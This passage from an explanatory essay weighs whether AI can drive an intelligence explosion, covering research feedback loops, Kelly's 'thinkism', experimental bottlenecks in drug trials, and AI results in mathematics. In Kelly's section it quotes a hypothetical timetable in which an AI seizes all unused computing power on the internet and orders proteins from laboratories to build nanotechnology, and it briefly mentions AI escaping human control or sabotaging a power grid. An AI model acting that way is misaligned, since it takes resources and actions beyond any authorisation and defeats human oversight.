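| Cunningham and colleagues | 9% | 59% |
| Naam, loop 5 times too weak | 3% | 33% |
| Naam, loop 10 times too weak | 1.5% | 29% |

Under either estimate, progress slows without extra people and chips. The estimates differ on how near the threshold is, and Chan and colleagues agree with Cunningham and colleagues that it is close.

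Naam's weakest assumption is that the loop's past strength is a good guide to its future strength. The share of Anthropic's research and development led by AI rose from 1 per cent to 26 per cent within half a year, so any average over that period mixes months when the loop hardly existed with months when it was much stronger. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, extends the same trend and forecasts nearly full automation by the end of 2027. But half a year of data could also be the early part of an S-curve, so Todd's forecast is no more reliable than Naam's.

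Naam wrote his essay in late September, almost six weeks before METR published its assessment, so his claim that there was no sign of acceleration is out of date, at least for Anthropic. His main conclusion still holds, because a company can double its pace by adding chips and staff along with AI, even if its feedback loop would fade without the extra chips and staff. He admitted that forecasters keep underestimating AI and that he might be doing the same, and he asked for better data.

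Noah Smith, the economics blogger who published Naam's essay, called himself agnostic because the argument rests on so many assumptions. He expected the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" with or without an intelligence explosion. By November, he had come to doubt that debates about AI safety should centre on whether one will happen (Smith, 2026, *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*).

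### Patel's case and his replies

Patel's argument is about what AI will soon be able to do, not how strong the loop has been so far. He thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and he bases this on its progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

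Patel quotes Ord's objection that AI can prove theorems but has shown little ability to ask powerful questions. He answers that this matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand and value a proof mainly for the ideas it leads to, while AI companies want methods that work and have made most of their progress without much new theory. He also draws on conversations with the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because many researchers had already seen what attention, its central component, could do. Persistent agents that combine known ideas might have found the transformer sooner.

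Anthropic similarly argues that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and that in between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. If so, AI could speed up most of the work even if it lacks good taste in research. But the rare new ideas would then become the bottleneck, and Anthropic concedes that the next stage of progress may need such an idea.

In November Patel went through his readers' objections with his colleague Max Farrens. One reader, Cindy Wu, had written that somebody has to define a good measure before AI can improve it, and that this is most of the difficulty. Lambert similarly complained that agents are good only at narrow optimisation. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replies that good measures already exist. They include how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how quickly it masters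 an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether a model that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity.

The first of these is an excellent guide for early training because it changes a little with every small improvement. But a model would fail the test of general relativity thousands of times in a row, and the failures would give an agent no hint about which change to try next. Patel argues more convincingly that improvements tend to spread. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also worked for text in general and for images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and the models became useful in many other fields. Progress on a narrow measure can therefore bring broad abilities, although nobody can rely on this.

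Farrens asked where the training data would come from. Patel had spent tens of thousands of dollars, up to $100,000, on computing for a study with Jerry Han, a Princeton student. They compared public data sets and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers learned to filter it and to generate artificial text, which takes skill in machine learning but no expertise in other subjects. Patel infers that AI able to do machine learning research could also improve the data.

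That resolves the worry that AI would have to wait for experts in every field, at least for pretraining, but it doesn't show that AI can do the research. Epoch AI's experiment gave the models what Patel thinks they need, a goal with a measurable result, and they still recovered only a small part of what people had found.

Patel expects automated research to compress the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into one year. That progress took OpenAI about six years, from 2020 to 2026, so his forecast requires progress about six times as fast as the average over that period. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is a twofold speedup.

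## Kevin Kelly's thinkism, 2008: can intelligence alone produce science?

Patel's forecast concerns AI research, where a data centre holds almost everything a researcher needs. Researchers in most sciences also need cells, patients, telescopes or furnaces. In *Thinkism* (2008), Kelly argued that believers in the Singularity had forgotten this. The title is his word for the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems without experiments or work in the world. He accepted that people could build machines as smart as themselves, and probably smarter, perhaps long before 2045. But he expected little to happen the day after the first one appeared.

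### What reading and reasoning can't supply

Kelly quoted a believer's timetable for those first days. Within hours, the AI takes over all the unused computing power on the internet. In a few more hours it learns to design artificial proteins, then emails orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later the proteins arrive by courier, and when somebody mixes them, they assemble into a tiny machine that can build better nanotechnology.

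Kelly thought this timetable confused intelligence with work. Biologists don't fully know how cells age, and he argued that no mind could find out by reading every published paper and thinking hard, because too much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. An AI couldn't produce a working fusion reactor in a day by thinking about past nuclear experiments. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Biological processes also take time, so an experiment on a cell or an animal lasts days, months or years, whoever designed it.

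He did expect AI to speed up science, perhaps significantly, and to raise questions that no person would think of. His argument therefore counts against an overnight transformation. But it doesn't support his much stronger conclusion that his readers needn't worry about the Singularity in their lifetimes. If each round of experiments takes two months, forty years leave room for 240 rounds.

One step in the timetable has partly happened, since AlphaFold can predict the shapes of most natural proteins very quickly. But it learned to do this from the measurements of earlier laboratory experiments.

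### The charge of magic

Kelly's complaint is a more precise version of a common one, that believers treat intelligence as a kind of magic. The essay *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* accuses them of assuming that intelligence is a black box, "a cornucopia that can sprout an abundance of novelty". In his 2014 Gizmodo debate with Dvorsky, Naam complained that people offered the Singularity as the answer to illness, climate change and poverty. He thought the word's vagueness encouraged "very sloppy and even magical reasoning".

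The charge of thinkism is fair when someone names a cause and a result but no steps in between. "AI will cure cancer because it will be superintelligent" gives a critic nothing to check. The timetable Kelly quoted is better because a chemist can object to any line of it, for example by pointing out that it allows no time for a protein that fails to assemble.

However, people can sometimes reasonably predict a result without knowing the steps. They can predict that the best chess program will beat a grandmaster without knowing which moves it will play, because the program has a record of winning. To predict a cure without describing the steps, believers would need a similar record of AI succeeding at medicine, and in 2014 there wasn't one.

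Naam could point to a discouraging record in drug research. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell for decades while computers improved enormously, a trend drug researchers call Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards). Chemists had expected computing power to help much more than it did, though more computing power is not the same as more intelligence. Dvorsky didn't dispute the point about drugs, but he was more worried about harm, and argued that a machine could do considerable damage without enormous processing power. The distinction is reasonable, since sabotaging a power grid requires much less new science than curing a disease.

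### A chariot and a half marathon

A year earlier, two mathematicians based in Sweden had argued about whether the method used by believers in the Singularity was a kind of thinkism, though neither used the word. In *Why "intelligence explosion" and many other futurist arguments are nonsense*, David Sumpter (2013), then a professor of applied mathematics at Uppsala University, accused believers of trying to answer distant questions by reasoning without data. He illustrated his point with a story about Mesopotamia 5,000 years ago.

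Sumpter tells a story about someone who sees a wheeled chariot for the first time and imagines vehicles without horses, then flying ones, then bombs that destroy whole cities. The neighbours call this nonsense and suggest getting on with the harvest. Sumpter thinks they are right, even though all of it eventually happens, because one passing chariot is almost no evidence for flying bombers. It is much better evidence that a four-wheeled wagon would work. By "nonsense" he meant a claim that the available data don't support, which may still be true. His list of modern equivalents of the wagon included a robot that could walk for two minutes in a light wind without falling over.

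Sumpter's post appeared on the blog of Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician in Gothenburg who was undecided about an intelligence explosion. Häggström (2013) replied the next day in *No nonsense*. He took Sumpter to be claiming that the subject is unscientific and that an explosion is very unlikely, and argued that Sumpter had established neither claim.

On the first, he compared the subject with climate science. Nobody can directly test a forecast for the year 2100 today, but climate scientists build such forecasts from parts they can test, such as the greenhouse effect and the carbon cycle. Häggström thought researchers could study an intelligence explosion in the same way, though he admitted climate science was incomparably more developed.

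For the second, he used his own running as an example. He had started the Gothenburg half marathon 16 times and finished every time. He put his chance of completing the first 500 metres of the next race at 0.995 and his chance of finishing at 0.97. The full race is about 42 times as long, but he was almost as likely to complete it. So an intelligence explosion isn't much less likely than a steady robot just because it is much harder to achieve.

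The example works because the stages of a race aren't independent. If each 500 metres carried a separate 0.5 per cent risk of failure, Häggström would finish only 81 per cent of the time. But a runner who is fit enough for the first stretch is usually fit enough for the others. Technology can be similar, because engineers who solve one problem often gain tools for the next. A commenter gave the example of Robert Goddard's early rockets, which struggled to fly straight for ten metres, half a century before people landed on the Moon.

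Sumpter answered that he had never called an intelligence explosion very unlikely and had written that he didn't know. He argued that Häggström could estimate 0.97 for the race because he had 16 finished races and the results of many similar runners to go on, but nobody had comparable data about an intelligence explosion. Sumpter recommended the example of Darwin, who sailed round the world for five years and questioned farmers about breeding before he set out his theory.

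Häggström was right that neither conclusion follows, and later research has strengthened his first point. Economists now estimate the returns to AI research, and METR measures how fast models improve. These are the testable parts he had in mind, though the estimates still conflict. Sumpter was right that the literature of 2013 contained much more argument than data, but he misread the data that existed. About a year after deep learning had begun its rapid rise, he described computer science as "in crisis at its lack of progress" and suggested that Häggström talk to people at a machine learning conference.

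A reader who sided with Häggström thought the real disagreement was about whether scientists can safely wait for data. They avoid grand theories because they usually can, but waiting could be a mistake if a technology might escape human control soon after it appears.

### Better, smaller and simultaneous experiments

The most detailed reply to Kelly is *Think Twice* (2013), an essay that disputes both of his premises. It answers the claim that reading isn't enough by listing discoveries that people could have made long before they did. Craftsmen were making lenses 2,700 years ago, but microscopes good enough to reveal cells came only in the seventeenth century. The ancient Egyptians and Greeks had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first one to carry people didn't fly until 1783. A smarter reader might find similar overlooked combinations in today's journals.

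That is a good answer to the claim that thinking about existing knowledge never produces anything new. But the examples were chosen in hindsight, and in all of them existing knowledge turned out to be sufficient, so we can't use them to estimate how many of today's problems can be solved the same way.

*Think Twice* responds to the claim that experiments take a fixed amount of time by suggesting that researchers choose them better, run them in parallel, use less material and speed up the processes themselves. It describes an automated laboratory that tests 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. A project of 1,000 one-week experiments would take about 19 years if they were done one after another. If none depended on the result of another, a large enough laboratory could finish them all in a week. If researchers had to run them in ten rounds, using the results of each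 to plan the next, the same laboratory would need ten weeks.

Intelligence can help because a good scientist needs fewer rounds of experiments, but it can't make a round shorter than the process under study. Researchers can study a thousand mice at once, but the mice still take two or three years to grow old.

*Think Twice* also imagines a mind that runs ten million times faster than ours, and suggests its calendar would be measured in microseconds. To such a mind, an experiment that takes a cell one day would seem to last 27,000 years. The extra speed would remove the delay between experiments but would not shorten the experiments themselves. The essay adds that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand. That could be true in some fields, but the essay gives no example, so the charge of magic seems fair here.

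Simulation could remove more of the delay. When Kelly republished his essay in a newsletter, a reader pointed out that scientists increasingly build "digital twins", detailed computer models of real systems. With a good enough model, scientists could run the experiment on a computer, as part of the thinking. Kelly had anticipated this in 2008. He agreed that people would simulate cells, but wrote that they would have to test each simulation against real cells, and could do so only as fast as real cells work.

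This problem is more serious where scientists know less. Engineers can trust a simulated bridge because people have measured steel and concrete for generations. A simulation of how a drug affects ageing over 20 years is much harder to trust. To check it, researchers have to wait 20 years or find an early sign in the blood that reliably predicts the later effect, and proving the sign is reliable also takes years.

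### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, tried to describe these limits without assuming that they would stop progress. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he borrowed the economic idea of marginal return, which is how much more one gets by adding a little of one input while the others stay the same. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) reprints his comparison with an air force, which needs both planes and pilots and gains little from more pilots when it has run out of planes. Amodei wanted people to ask what a task needs besides intelligence, and when being smarter stops helping.

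His list of limits overlaps considerably with Kelly's. Cells and machines work at their own speed, some data don't exist, some systems are too chaotic to predict, human laws and habits slow change, and nobody can break the laws of physics. He therefore rejected the idea that AI would transform the world within days, but he also rejected the view that these limits would make greater intelligence almost useless. He thought they would hold AI back in the short run, but that over time AI could find ways around many of them, for instance by inventing better instruments.

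For biology, Amodei predicted that AI could make discoveries at least ten times as fast, so that 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10. He had in mind a "virtual biologist" that designs and directs experiments as well as analysing their results. He later repeated in *The Adolescence of Technology* that such an AI would have to be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields.

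Amodei answers the charge of magical thinking better than most believers because he explains what slows each kind of work and how AI might help. He also expected AI to contribute less to its own improvement than many people imagine, because the returns to intelligence diminish there too. His factor of ten is still a judgement, though, and his company sells AI.

### A ten-year drug programme

Suppose a new drug takes ten years, two for thinking and eight for trials. If AI did all the thinking instantly, the drug would still take eight years, so the programme would be only 10/8 = 1.25 times as fast. This calculation uses the same bottleneck formula as Thorstad's. In the table, the total stays at ten years and the share spent on thinking varies.

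| Years of thinking | Years of other work | Total if thinking is 10 times faster | Total if thinking takes no time | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9.1 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 8 | 8.2 | 8 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.5 | 5 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.8 | 2 | 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 1.9 | 1 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 100 |

When thinking is a small part of the work, a more intelligent AI saves little time. In the second row, thinking ten times faster saves 1.8 years, and even infinitely fast thinking would save only 2. To make the whole programme ten times faster, AI would also have to cut the trials from eight years to less than one.

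Amodei thought AI could shorten trials considerably. He argued that they are slow largely because most drugs work only slightly, so doctors need many patients to distinguish a small benefit from chance. The number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect, so testing a drug that works twice as well takes about a quarter as many. Recruiting fewer patients takes less time, but doctors still have to follow each one long enough to see whether the drug helps.

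The example also leaves out how many drugs succeed. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If better design raised the success rate from one in ten to three in ten, the same trials would produce three times as many approved drugs, although each drug would still take as long as before. Companies could also run more trials at once if they had enough money, doctors and patients. Kelly's argument is about how long each result takes, so it doesn't rule out getting more results in the same period. Amodei's tenfold increase in the rate of discovery is therefore easier to believe than a tenfold cut in the time each drug takes.

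### Mathematics, where thinking is nearly enough

Mathematics belongs near the bottom of the table, since proving a theorem requires no experiments. If Kelly's argument is right, AI should succeed fastest there, and in 2026 it did. In mid-2025, AI had only just matched the world's best school pupils at mathematics. djbinder (2026) writes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI, or people with heavy help from it, solved dozens of open problems within a few months, and that nothing in the history of science compares with this.

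In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results that OpenAI released in October, or 21 per cent. Most of the others are general proofs, so AI was not mainly finding exceptions to other people's conjectures.

Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing. The model succeeded on about 9 per cent of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had posed. Mathematics may require only thinking, but most of these problems required more or better thinking than the model could do.

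Some of the successes fit the claim in *Think Twice* about overlooked combinations. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes an unusual trick he had used in his work, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. He was stunned to find it in the AI solutions to two almost unrelated problems. The trick was in the published literature, and people could have applied it to both.

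On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks that is probably more Lean code than people had ever written.

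Independent mathematicians needed only a day to check the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the four tests it passed. The formal statement had to match the hypothesis, the code had to run without errors, it had to prove that exact statement, and several independent programs had to accept every step. No drug could go from a claim to a confirmed result in a day, however good the idea behind it.

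Finding the proof took much longer than checking it. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 035* that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated attempts, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. Understanding the proof may take even longer. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Alpöge's short outline made no sense to experts. Aaronson expects the October results to lead to practical uses once mathematicians understand the new ideas. Human understanding could therefore become the bottleneck even in mathematics, unless people also leave it to AI to apply the ideas.

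Progress was less dramatic on a problem that depends on searching. An elliptic curve is an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2, and its rank is roughly the number of independent solutions in fractions needed to generate all the others. Mathematicians don't know whether ranks have a limit, so they look for curves of higher rank. Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie* reports that AI found curves of rank 30 and 31, and that the last record set by people alone had taken 18 years. Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* reports that Claude needed only days to beat that record. In October, theHigherGeometer (2026) announced on Mastodon that Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li had found a curve of rank at least 32.

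The record rose three times in a few months, which is fast by human standards, but by one rank each time. Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, so the record has risen by only four in twenty years. Mathematicians don't know whether ranks have a limit. Without a new idea, searching for extreme examples is somewhat like laboratory work, because somebody has to examine the candidates.

### A calculation in theoretical physics

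Theoretical physics also has problems that need only thought. In 2026 Anthropic's models completed an extremely long calculation in quantum field theory, the theory that describes subatomic particles. According to an entry on the blog aggregator Planet Musings, the media over-hyped this, but it was a significant accomplishment that surprised the experts.

The entry also describes the calculation as, in a sense, a mathematics problem that by itself brings no fundamental new insight into physics. A correct calculation shows what a theory predicts, but observations are needed to test the prediction.

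So Kelly's remark about the collider still holds. But if AI makes such calculations routine, physicists can work out the consequences of many more theories before choosing which experiment to build.

### Rentosertib, where patients set the pace

Medicine belongs near the top of the table. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs and makes breathing progressively harder. Such a drug has to go through several rounds of human trials. The last and largest, Phase 3, comes just before a company applies for approval.

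Insilico said in 2022 that it had taken only 30 months to get from the start of the project to the first full trial in people, which is quick for a new drug. Full results from a trial testing whether the drug seemed to work appeared about three years later, in 2025. Even if AI had done the first 30 months' work instantly, those results would still have taken about three years, and Phase 3 would take more time.

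Biology explains only part of the waiting. In the trial that Xu and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 71 patients took rentosertib or a placebo for only 12 weeks. Most of the three years went on other things, which in any drug programme include testing safety, finding patients, getting permission, raising money and analysing results. AI could speed up some of these steps and governments could speed up others. The final trial is harder to shorten because doctors want to know whether the drug still protects the lungs after many months.

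We can't judge from one drug what AI will do for medicine, and this one may yet fail. The contrast with mathematics is also partly due to the age of the technology, since the AI that found the drug around 2020 was far weaker than the systems that proved theorems in 2026. Companies have also trained their models heavily on mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. But even with a better AI in 2020, researchers would still have had to wait for the same trials in patients. The contrast therefore supports Kelly's claim that intelligence can't replace experiments, but, at least for mathematics, it refutes his suggestion that thinking may be only a small part of science.

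AI research lies between the two. Its experiments take computing time, but researchers don't have to wait for cells to divide. More efficient software can also shorten the next experiment, whereas a better theory of ageing doesn't make mice age faster in the lab. Kelly's objection is therefore much stronger against a sudden transformation of medicine than against a software intelligence explosion. AI could improve enormously while new drugs took as long to develop as they did before.
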